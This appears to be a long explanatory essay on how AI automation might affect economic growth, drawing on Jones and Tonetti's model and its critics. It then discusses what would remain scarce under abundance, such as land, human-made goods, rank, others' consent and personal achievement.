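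The share of past growth that came from automation therefore depends on what is included. It is zero if only the moment a task switches to machines counts. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk the two gave at Princeton's online seminar in February, puts the share at around half. In March they estimated that private business would have lost 87 per cent of its productivity growth since 1950 if machines had kept improving but had never taken over another task. The tasks that machines already did would have become so cheap that further improvement hardly mattered. Freezing automation in 1987 would have removed half of the growth since then in retailing and software, and a fifth in the computer industry.

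The 87 per cent figure is sensitive to its assumptions. Jones and Tonetti find that it falls to 57 per cent when σ is 0.1. They also find that if automation went only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the evidence would no longer show that machines improved much faster than people, and the calculation would give no usable answer for private business. The broad finding, that growth came from using improving machines on more tasks, fits the history of farming, where combine harvesters replaced people threshing by hand. But the exact share depends on a language model's estimates of how people worked in 1950.

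### Two simulated futures

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Part of each year's output pays for research that improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks and raise output. This loop speeds up growth, while weak links and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas slow it down. In their calibration, research spending must rise eightfold each time the stock of ideas doubles to keep that stock growing at the same rate.

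They simulate two futures from 2020. In one, machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have in business generally. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve 9.5 points a year faster, as they have in the computer industry. Jones's slides for a May 2026 talk, also titled *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, give newer results than the March paper.

| | Machines improve as in business generally | All machines improve as in the computer industry |
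|---|---|---|
| Growth of income per person at the start | 2.0% a year | 4.7% a year |
| Growth in 2040 | 2.3% a year | 13% a year |
| Income in 2040, compared with the old trend | 1.04 times | 3.2 times |

The fast path has changed a good deal between versions of Jones and Tonetti's paper. In March, its growth in 2040 was 9.6 per cent. On the slow path, the extra income by 2060 was 19 per cent in the January draft, 13 per cent in March and 15 per cent in May.

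Growth after that depends on the last few tasks. If people must always do 3 per cent of them, growth eventually falls to 0.5 per cent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. If machines eventually do everything, growth keeps accelerating, and in the March version of the fast path income becomes infinite before 2060. Limits on energy would constrain growth long before then. On the slow path, whether machines eventually do every task makes almost no difference for the first 75 years.

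Φ measures how strongly each round of growth feeds the next. Below 1, growth settles at a steady rate, and above 1 it accelerates without end. Φ is 0.95 on the slow path, just below the threshold, and 2.06 on the fast one. The slow path's growth rate would eventually reach 19 per cent a year, but too slowly to make much difference this century.

According to *AI与我们的经济未来* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese translation of Jones's article, he has been on leave from Stanford and working for the AI company Anthropic since 30 June 2026, and the company first approached him when the article was already in proof. His forecasts are also well below those of many people at AI companies, so his job at Anthropic is little reason to discount them.

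### What the critics would change

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces the dispute to how seriously economists take weak links. Coey thinks that Jones and Tonetti measure past automation reasonably but that their forecast will persuade few AI optimists, because nothing in their model is specific to AI. He suggests several changes but concedes that suggesting them is much easier than building the models.

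Probably the strongest objection is that companies can aim their research. In the model, new ideas improve machines at every task together, but real companies would concentrate on the tasks that hold everything else back, since solving those pays best. High rewards do not guarantee success, though. Construction firms have had good reason to replace expensive workers for decades, yet official figures show that American construction still produces less per worker than it did in 1970.

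Coey also doubts that research will stay as hard as it has been. AI might help scientists combine earlier results and choose better experiments. If each doubling of knowledge required four times as much research spending instead of eight, Φ on the slow path would rise from 0.95 to about 1.4, and growth would eventually explode. But easier research alone would not make this happen soon. Jones and Tonetti give a rough formula for the years until income becomes infinite, 1/((Φ − 1)*g*), where *g* is the starting growth rate. With growth starting at 2 per cent, that is about 120 years.

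He goes further by proposing to treat AI agents, or digital workers, as a third kind of input, which people could build up much faster than the human workforce grows. In the equations, a digital worker that can fully replace a person at some tasks is much like another machine, so adding it amounts to assuming that machines will take over those tasks sooner. The model's results then depend more on how much sooner this happens than on anything else in the model.

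Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, disagrees with Jones on this point. He expects growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, compared with 13 per cent on the fastest simulated path. He gives the model's elasticity as 0.2, which fits the 68 per cent loss that Neely reports, so Jones and Tonetti seem to have lowered it since March. McCluskey agrees that the elasticity slows growth while people do the scarce tasks, but argues that it stops mattering once those tasks no longer involve human labour. He expects robots that can do general work about as well as a typical person by around 2030.

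McCluskey's evidence is that AI has learned to transfer skills between tasks, a change too recent to show up in data that end between 2017 and 2023. He also points to the steady lengthening of the tasks that AI agents can complete, which the evaluation group METR measures. That trend comes mostly from software, and he extends it to physical work with much less support. Jones lists jobs that he thinks people will keep for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or helping a confused dementia patient through the night. McCluskey expects that by about 2030 machines will do better than people at any of these jobs that growth requires.

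Even if McCluskey is right about what robots will be able to do, someone would still have to build them. Epoch AI thought current suppliers could support production of 500,000 humanoids a year. A decade at that rate would produce five million, while more than three billion people work. Closing that gap takes about nine doublings of output. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that output would double once a year if robots ran the factories. At that pace, a start in 2030 would bring the number of robots close to the number of workers by 2040. If output doubled every three years, it would take until the late 2050s. McCluskey's date therefore depends on robots being both capable by 2030 and able to build more of themselves quickly.

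### Automating everything that growth needs

McCluskey concedes that people may go on caring for dementia patients or playing sport, but says growth does not depend on such work. The economist Pascual Restrepo makes the same distinction formally in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025). He separates bottleneck work, without which the economy cannot keep growing, from supplementary work, which can stay fixed while everything else expands. He assumes that enough computing power could do any kind of valuable work, and that computing power keeps growing.

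From these assumptions, he shows that the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work. Suppose only people did one essential task. As everything else grew, the value of doing a little more of that task would rise without limit. It would eventually exceed the cost of the computing power needed to do the task by machine, however much that was, and firms would automate it. Once firms have automated all such tasks, output grows in proportion to computing power. If computing power grows by 30 per cent a year, the economy eventually does too.

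People could still work, but nobody would pay them more than the cost of the computing power that could replace them. Labour's share of income would shrink towards zero, though wages need not.

Restrepo's result counters the claim that weak links must limit growth for ever, but it does not predict when they would stop doing so. It also assumes that every essential task needs a finite amount of computing. If machines can never do one of those tasks, the economy resembles Jones and Tonetti's case in which people always do 3 per cent of tasks. Restrepo's assumption looks safe for electrical work, since no law of physics prevents a machine from doing it. It is less safe for work that people value because a person does it, and the outcome then depends on whether growth requires that work.

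Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu's *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews the debate over whether AI could raise economic growth to about ten times its present rate, and finds three main reasons to expect it.

Their first reason is that AI could restore an old feedback loop. Twice as many workers with twice as many machines produce twice as much. But everyone can use a new idea at once, so if the extra people also produce extra ideas, output more than doubles. For most of history, more output fed more people, who had more ideas. The loop weakened when richer families began having fewer children. With AI, people can use some of the economy's output to build more workers, so the number of workers could again grow with the economy.

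They also argue that the AI workforce could grow very fast, much as Davidson and Hadshar later argued for robots. The remaining reason is that automating many tasks within a short period would give output a large one-time boost. The formula for free tasks implies that, at σ = 0.3, making 90 per cent of tasks by cost free multiplies output by 27 if workers and machines move to the remaining tasks. Growth then averages 39 per cent a year if this takes ten years, 12 per cent if it takes thirty, and 3 per cent if it takes a century. People who agree on how far AI will eventually raise output can therefore give growth forecasts that differ more than tenfold, depending on how long they expect it to take.

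Erdil and Besiroglu weighed nine objections to the idea that AI could cause explosive growth, including regulation, production bottlenecks and the difficulty of making AI do what people intend. They judged most of these unlikely to be decisive, and concluded that explosive growth was plausible if AI could broadly replace human labour, but that nobody should be highly confident of it. They left open several questions, including how fast automation would happen. AI has since improved very quickly, which strengthens the case that it could replace much cognitive work, but the evidence that it has begun to do so across the economy is weaker.

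### What the productivity figures show

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson estimates that American output per hour rose by about 2.7 per cent in 2025, nearly double its average of 1.4 per cent over the previous decade. He takes this as a sign that businesses are starting to benefit from their earlier investment in AI. But The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* points out that much of the growth in output could come from spending on AI infrastructure, and that Brynjolfsson co-founded a company that helps businesses adopt AI. Brynjolfsson agrees that the figures are noisy and that confirming a trend takes several quarters.

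The later figures do not show productivity growth continuing to accelerate. Output per hour in American businesses outside farming rose by 2.1 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November, which was at the low end of the range for the past two years. Growth of this size has happened before without lasting. Output per hour grew by nearly 3 per cent a year from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s, as businesses adopted computers and the internet, but growth then slowed.

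These figures can be compared only roughly with Jones and Tonetti's paths, because the model tracks income per person and starts in 2020. On the fast path, growth would already be about 6 per cent a year, which is clearly not happening. That rules out the path's timing, though growth could still accelerate later. The slow path is much harder to test because it adds only 0.3 points to annual growth over twenty years, less than the figures vary from year to year. Growth of 2.1 per cent is consistent with that path but could also occur if AI had no effect.

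Brynjolfsson expects a delay between a major technology and its benefits, because companies first have to reorganise their work and train their staff. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, think such human and organisational change will affect the pace more than capability will. They call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. But they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on easily checked tasks and on open-ended ones. If they are right, McCluskey's capable robots could arrive on time and still take decades to change the economy.

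Factory owners took about forty years to get the full benefit of electricity. At first they replaced one big steam engine with one big electric motor. Output rose much more once they gave each machine its own motor and rebuilt the factory around the order of the work. The more recent transition to self-driving cars has also been slow, and Jones dates its start to a robot car race in 2005.

AI could shorten the delay by doing some of the reorganising, and a new company can build its work around AI from the start. Competition would then drive out firms that changed too slowly. This works best where customers can switch easily, as with software suppliers. It would take much longer in hospitals, courts and schools, which contain many of the remaining weak links and where a new competitor may need a licence or public money before it can open.

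## What would stay scarce if machines could make almost everything?

Food, clothes, software and medical advice would cost almost nothing if the slow reorganising were over and machines did every task that growth needs. People would still compete for whatever machines could not make more of, and would probably spend a larger share of their money on it than they do now.

### Why spending moves to what stays expensive

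A tailor makes two shirts an hour, a barber gives two haircuts an hour, and both earn the same, so a haircut costs as much as a shirt. Then machines let the tailor make twenty shirts an hour. Barbers' pay has to keep up with tailors' pay, or barbers would change jobs, so a haircut now costs as much as ten shirts. A family that buys one haircut for every shirt used to spend half its budget on haircuts and now spends 91 per cent. The family is still better off, because an hour's pay buys nearly twice as many shirts and haircuts as before.

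Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who studied the rising cost of live performance in the 1960s. Weak links hold back growth through the same arithmetic. But changing relative prices are only part of the reason spending shifts. People also want different things as they get richer, since they can eat only so much food. *What will be scarce?* (April 2026), by Alex Imas, cites a study by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, which estimates that rising incomes account for over three quarters of the historical shift from farming to manufacturing to services, and changing prices for only about a quarter. Imas is an economist at the University of Chicago who also directs research on the economics of advanced AI at Google DeepMind.

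Spending can shift towards something that gets cheaper if people keep finding new uses for it. In a June 2026 discussion with Imas and Philip Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that an H100 chip cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, although the world had far more computing power by then. Better models had made each chip more useful. Imas accepts that computing power, energy and land may all absorb a great deal of income. Building more factories can relieve a shortage of chips, but not a shortage of land on the Bay of Naples.

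### Land and location

Suppose a hundred families want the ten houses on a small bay. The ten highest bidders get them, and the price settles just above what the eleventh family will pay. If every family becomes a hundred times richer, they can all buy far more of everything else, but the bids for the houses rise too and the same ten families get them.

The share of income people would spend on such places depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between land and everything else. The table assumes that land starts at 5 per cent of spending and that everything else becomes a hundred times more plentiful while the amount of land stays the same. The price of land relative to other goods then rises by a factor of 100^(1/σ).

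| σ | Rise in the relative price of land | Share of spending that goes on land |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10,000 times | 84% |
| 1 | 100 times | 5% |
| 2 | 10 times | 0.5% |

Most estimates for housing put σ below 1, which points to the top row. But these estimates come from much smaller changes in price and income, and at ten thousand times the price people would look hard for a substitute.

House prices since 1870 offer a partial test. *No Price Like Home* (2017), by Knoll, Schularick and Steger, tracks them in fourteen rich countries. After allowing for inflation, prices stayed roughly flat until the middle of the twentieth century, although incomes were growing. Then they rose strongly, and higher land prices, rather than building costs, accounted for about 80 per cent of the rise. Knoll, Schularick and Steger favour the explanation that prices stayed flat because railways, trams and later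 cars brought a lot of cheap land within reach of the cities, an effect that eventually wore off.

New building can do the same. If all 8.2 billion people lived as densely as the residents of Manhattan, they would fit into about 290,000 square kilometres, slightly less than the area of Italy. In many cities, the obstacle to denser building is planning law. Auckland changed its rules in 2016 to allow denser housing on about three quarters of its residential land, and construction rose sharply. Towers can give many more people a home near the centre, but each one may block someone's view of the harbour.

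The reason people want to live in a place also matters. Patel argued that a house is valuable mainly because it is close to other people, and that this closeness will matter much less for production once machines do the work. Trammell doubted that the rich will bid up the price of ordinary houses. The pandemic gave some support to Patel's view. When office workers could stay at home, rents and house prices in the centres of large American cities fell relative to those in the suburbs. So automation could make land near offices cheaper and land near beaches or interesting neighbours more expensive.

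A good enough simulation could give everyone a private Mediterranean bay. That may be enough for someone who wants the light and the sound of the water, but it would not satisfy someone who wants to live where their grandparents lived. Virtual land can also be made scarce on purpose. Decentraland, a virtual world that opened in 2020, divided its land into about 90,000 plots and promised not to make many more. In November 2021 a company paid about $2.4 million for a group of them, hoping for a fashionable address. Prices then collapsed, because plots were worth having only if other people wanted to be there too, and few came.

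Space settlement would add land. Mars has about as much surface as the Earth has dry land, and settlers could also build rotating habitats from asteroids, as the physicist Gerard O'Neill proposed in the 1970s. If each square metre of floor needed ten tonnes of material, about as much shielding as the Earth's atmosphere provides, the asteroid belt could, with enough energy and time, supply about 1,600 times the Earth's land area. That is 29 square kilometres for every person alive, more than enough for everyone to have a private beach. If the population grew by 1 per cent a year, though, people would be as crowded as they are now after about 740 years. Distance would also limit what the new land could offer. Radio signals between the asteroid belt and the Earth take ten minutes or more each way, so people living there could not hold a live conversation with anyone on Earth.

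### Goods that are worth more because a person made them

Imas expects other people to stay scarce too. As machines make ordinary goods cheap, he argues, spending and jobs will shift to what he calls the relational sector, where part of a product's value comes from the particular human who provided it. He includes nurses, teachers, therapists, childcare workers and hotel staff as well as artists. He claims only that wages will not shrink to nothing, not that they will keep their present share of income, and he thinks the argument fits rich countries better than poor ones that depend on exporting commodities.

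His opening example is Starbucks. Machines can make coffee, and the company spent years reducing the work its staff did, but it then decided this had been a mistake and hired more baristas. Its chief executive credited handwritten notes on cups, ceramic mugs and comfortable seats with persuading customers to stay. This is weak evidence, since customers may just have wanted a shorter queue or a better chair. Household spending is stronger evidence. In 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent about 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, but the gap was much wider for dining out, entertainment and education.

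To explain the psychology, Imas draws on the literary critic René Girard's idea that people want things because others want them. *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion* (Imas and Madarász, 2023) turns this into a formula. Suppose you would value an object at *v* based on your own taste alone, and the person who most wants it but cannot have it values it at *w*, which is more than *v*. The object is then worth *v* + α(*w* − *v*) to you, where α measures how much you enjoy having what the other person lacks. If α is 0.5, a shirt you would otherwise value at $4 is worth $7 to you when that person values it at $10.

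Imas and Madarász tested this in four experiments with real money. In one, people in a laboratory bid for a T-shirt made for the study. In some sessions everyone could bid, and in others a die roll publicly barred a few people first. The median offer was $2.50 when nobody was barred and $5 when some people were, which is the source of Imas's statement that willingness to pay roughly doubled. However, Imas and Madarász describe the increase in that study as nearly 50 per cent. In a later online experiment with 100 people and a print of a painting, the median rose from $4 to $6, so a gain of about half is the safer summary.

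The other two experiments help explain why. In an auction for a shirt, experimenters randomly excluded two of six bidders, and the remaining four bid nearly 60 per cent more on average than six bidders with nobody excluded, although they faced less competition. Most of the effect disappeared when the experimenters excluded the people who wanted the shirt least. In an online study of 446 people, offers for a print rose as more strangers risked exclusion, but not when bidders knew that the strangers wanted it no more than they did. That is hard to explain if people only take scarcity as a sign of quality. Among those told that the strangers wanted the print at least as much as they did, about half offered more as the risk of exclusion grew, and a fifth offered less. The objects were cheap and the bidders were spending money the experimenters had given them, so these results are weak evidence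 of how people would spend a fortune.

In the art-print study, barring 40 per cent of customers raised the seller's best possible profit only if each print cost at least $2 to supply. Below that, the seller did better by selling to everyone. If machines push costs towards zero, some companies may therefore have less reason to keep products scarce on purpose.

Imas's figures for AI art come from newer work with Graelin Mandel, which his essay summarises in a few sentences. People bid for physical prints after learning how much AI had been involved in making them. Being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44 per cent and that of an AI-made print by 21 per cent. Imas thinks people see anything an AI makes as something it could always make again. Two months later, he told Patel that an AI print's value was the same whether there was one copy or 500. Both accounts suggest that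 being the only copy adds less value to an AI print than to a human-made one, but the size of the difference is uncertain without the full results.

Other studies find that people rate a work lower when they think a machine made it. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews experiments in which people found the same paintings less beautiful, profound and valuable when they were labelled as AI-made, even if they said they could not tell AI paintings from human ones. In a survey for *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9 per cent of people said they would pay more for human-made creative work, though the survey did not test whether they actually would. People's judgements also depend on what they compare a work with. In the experiments in *Will AI art devalue human creativity?*, people gave more credit to an artist who worked with AI if they had first considered art made by AI alone.

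The premium in these studies depends on what buyers believe, so sellers could easily obtain it by passing off machine-made work as human. *Beauty Is Human* states in its subtitle that when people love AI-generated art, they think a human made it. If machines can imitate any style, sellers of human work will need proof of origin that buyers trust, as sellers of diamonds and old wine already do.

Photography is the nearest historical parallel. Imas recalls in *Someday we will all be artists* that after 1839 a camera could produce in minutes a portrait that had taken a painter weeks. Painting survived and became more inventive as the Impressionists and their successors pursued what a camera could not record. But many portrait painters lost their living, because most of their customers had wanted a likeness and did not care whether a painter made it.

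### Trammell's singers

Trammell accepts that people will always value some things for their human element, but he doubts they will spend much of their money on them. He told Patel to imagine someone in medieval Mongolia forecasting the effects of automation, who might have predicted that people would soon have enough yogurt, yurts and horses and would spend all their money on singers. In fact people invented many other things to buy, and the share they spend on singers has stayed tiny. In a comment under Imas's essay, Trammell adds that at any one time the rich spend more than the poor on human performance, and that this has probably been true since the Dark Ages. Yet we are hundreds of times richer than people were then and still spend almost nothing on it.

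The answer depends on how quickly people tire of machine-made goods. If machines supply ten times as much and the value people put on one more unit falls to a twentieth, spending on those goods halves relative to spending on singers. If the value falls only to a fifth, that ratio doubles. New products keep the value of one more unit from falling, so Trammell expects the human share of spending to stay small, though he says it could go either way.

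Imas replied in the discussion that singers are the wrong comparison. A doctor's job is mostly paperwork, calls and diagnosis, and machines may do all of that. Imas still counts the job as relational if patients will pay extra for a person to give them the news and stay with them. He notes that jobs like these, including those in care, education and hospitality, employ nearly 50 million people in the United States. That number overstates his case because it includes both work that machines cannot yet do and work that people would refuse to let them do, and only the second kind would remain once machines were capable enough. He concedes that nobody has the data to separate the two, and proposes asking people what they would pay for the same service with and without a human in each task.

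He also points out that billionaires today have handmade clothes and private chefs. Trammell answers that this is like predicting the budget of an American on $40,000 a year from that of a medieval Englishman forty times richer than his neighbours. Trammell's comparison is also flawed, because a billionaire, unlike the medieval man, can choose between handmade and machine-made goods. But it holds for products that nobody has invented yet.

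The relational sector is also limited because every hour of undivided attention one person receives is an hour someone else gives, so people cannot, on average, receive more than they give. If everyone spent twenty hours a week teaching, nursing or listening to one other person at a time, the average person would receive twenty hours. Machines can free people from other work, but they cannot give everybody a full-time human tutor, nurse and chef. A singer can perform for ten thousand people at once, but none of them has the singer's undivided attention.

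### First place

In 1930, John Maynard Keynes distinguished needs that people feel whatever their neighbours have from needs whose satisfaction makes them feel superior to their neighbours. He thought economic growth could satisfy the first kind within a century, but that the second might be insatiable. Fred Hirsch, a British economist, built a theory on a similar distinction in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). He separated the material economy, where output can keep rising, from the positional economy, which consists of things that are scarce by nature or by social arrangement, or that crowding spoils. The positional economy includes senior jobs and cottages in quiet countryside, which stops being quiet when everyone can afford a cottage there. Hirsch compared the competition for such things to a crowd at a parade, where one person who stands on tiptoe sees better, but if everyone does,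 they all make the effort and nobody sees better.

The economist Gordon Tullock later gave a formula for how much this can waste. Two people compete for a prize worth *V*, and each one's chance of winning is their share of the total spending. If they spend *x* and *y*, the person spending *x* expects to gain *Vx*/(*x* + *y*) − *x*. This is largest when *Vy* = (*x* + *y*)², and since the other person reasons the same way, both spend *V*/4. For a job worth £100,000 more than the alternative, each would spend £25,000 on extra qualifications and still have an even chance. Ten rivals would together spend 90 per cent of the prize. If everyone grew richer and valued the prize ten times as highly, they would spend ten times as much without improving anyone's chances.

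Some of that spending is useful, since people learn something from an extra degree. Goods also differ in how positional they are. In a survey published in 1998, Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked people at the Harvard School of Public Health to choose between earning $50,000 where others earned $25,000 and earning $100,000 where others earned $200,000, with the same prices in both cases. About half preferred the smaller income. Far fewer preferred a shorter holiday that was still longer than other people's. Abundance could therefore fully satisfy some wants while people competed over others as much as before.

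Logic limits the supply of the purest positional goods, such as the title of best chess player, so no machine can give two people sole first place. At the Tokyo Olympics, the high jumpers Mutaz Essa Barshim and Gianmarco Tamberi tied and agreed to share the gold medal rather than hold a jump-off. This gave them joint rather than sole first place, and it worked because both were happy with it. Three years later in Paris, Hamish Kerr and Shelby McEwen also tied, but they chose to keep jumping until one of them won.

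A natural reply is that people can create more contests. Boxing has seventeen traditional weight classes and four main organisations that award world titles, so up to 68 men can be world champion at once. Robert Nozick argued similarly in 1974 that a society could spread self-esteem more widely by having many different things to be good at. Machines could help by inventing games for every combination of talents and finding well-matched opponents.

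This works up to a point, because people have limited attention. If there were eight billion contests, each with a different winner, and every person followed twenty of them closely, the average winner would have twenty followers. That is about the standing of the best fiddler in a village. Many people would be glad of it, but not those who want to be famous. People also rank the contests themselves, which is why boxing fans care most about the fighter who holds all four belts in a weight class.

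In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom considers a world at technological maturity and treats the wish for relative standing as one of the few that general abundance cannot satisfy, since one person can rise in rank only if another falls. But he also supposes that technology could by then reshape minds as easily as objects. People might choose to stop caring about rank, or to enjoy the feeling of being champion without beating anyone. Either change would end the frustration, but two people still could not both hold sole first place, and someone who cares about actually winning has a reason to refuse both changes.

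### Goals that need other people's agreement

In 2006 Edith Macefield, who was in her eighties, refused an offer of about $1 million for her small house in Seattle, and the developers built a shopping centre around three sides of it. They had the money, plans and machines but not her agreement, and greater wealth made no difference because she did not want more money.

Being loved, forgiven or trusted by a particular person would stay scarce because it depends on that person's choice, and the same is true of many of the things people care about most. Better technology can improve the odds by introducing people who would never otherwise have met, but it cannot make their choices match. If ten people each pick a favourite at random from the same ten possible partners, the chance that all ten favourites are different is about one in 2,800. In 1962 David Gale and Lloyd Shapley proved that two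 equal groups can always be paired off so that no two people would both prefer each other to their partners, but such a pairing does not guarantee anyone their first choice.

Someone who wants to be chosen freely cannot get that by controlling the other person's choice, even though a superintelligence might be able to talk almost anyone into almost anything and a drug might produce a very good imitation of love. An artificial companion takes nobody's freedom away, and for some people it may be enough. But it cannot fulfill a wish that concerns one particular human being, and no technology could obtain forgiveness from someone who has died.

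Power over rivals would stay scarce because the rivals want it too. In 1906 Britain launched HMS Dreadnought, a battleship so advanced that it made every earlier one obsolete, including Britain's own. Germany could then compete almost from a fresh start, and an expensive race followed. Trammell told Patel that people may get into a similar arms race over what everyone else believes, accumulating wealth without limit because they want political, philosophical or religious influence. In Tullock's formula, if all the rivals become a thousand times richer and spend a thousand times as much, each one's chance of winning stays the same.

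Two countries cannot each be stronger than the other, but both can be safe from attack. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Britain, the United States and Japan agreed to hold their battleships in a ratio of roughly 5:5:3, and scrapped ships to comply. The treaty saved them a great deal of money and required no new technology, but it lasted only until Japan withdrew in the 1930s. Machines might make such agreements easier by monitoring compliance more closely, though each side would have to allow the monitoring.

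### Goals that people have to reach themselves

On 14 May 2005 the French pilot Didier Delsalle landed a helicopter on the summit of Everest. Technology like his might one day let anyone who asks stand on the summit, but nobody thinks Delsalle climbed the mountain. Similarly, Rosie Ruiz was the first woman to cross the finish line of the 1980 Boston Marathon, but she had joined the race near the end, and the organisers took away her title eight days later.

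The philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. Golfers could carry the ball to the hole, but the rules that forbid this are what make golf possible, so a better machine for moving balls would not help them. Nobody can achieve such goals on demand, because the work is part of the goal. They are not scarce in the way land is, though, since one person running a marathon doesn't prevent another from running one.

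Bostrom thinks that far fewer activities have this form than people suppose. He imagines a pill that gives all the bodily benefits of exercise, which would leave someone who runs only for health with no reason to run. With enough control over the brain, technology might also install a knowledge of French without any lessons. That would satisfy someone who wanted to read Proust but not someone who wanted to learn French through their own effort, and most language students probably want some of both. Part of Bostrom's answer is that people can set themselves artificial purposes, as players of games do. He adds that other people's wishes and shared traditions can also give someone a reason to act in person. For example, if your daughter wants you to speak at her wedding, sending a more eloquent machine would not fulfill her wish.

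It is up to the people involved to decide how much help is too much, and they often disagree. Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay climbed Everest with bottled oxygen in 1953. Reinhold Messner and Peter Habeler reached the top without it in 1978, and some climbers have regarded bottled oxygen as a kind of cheating ever since.
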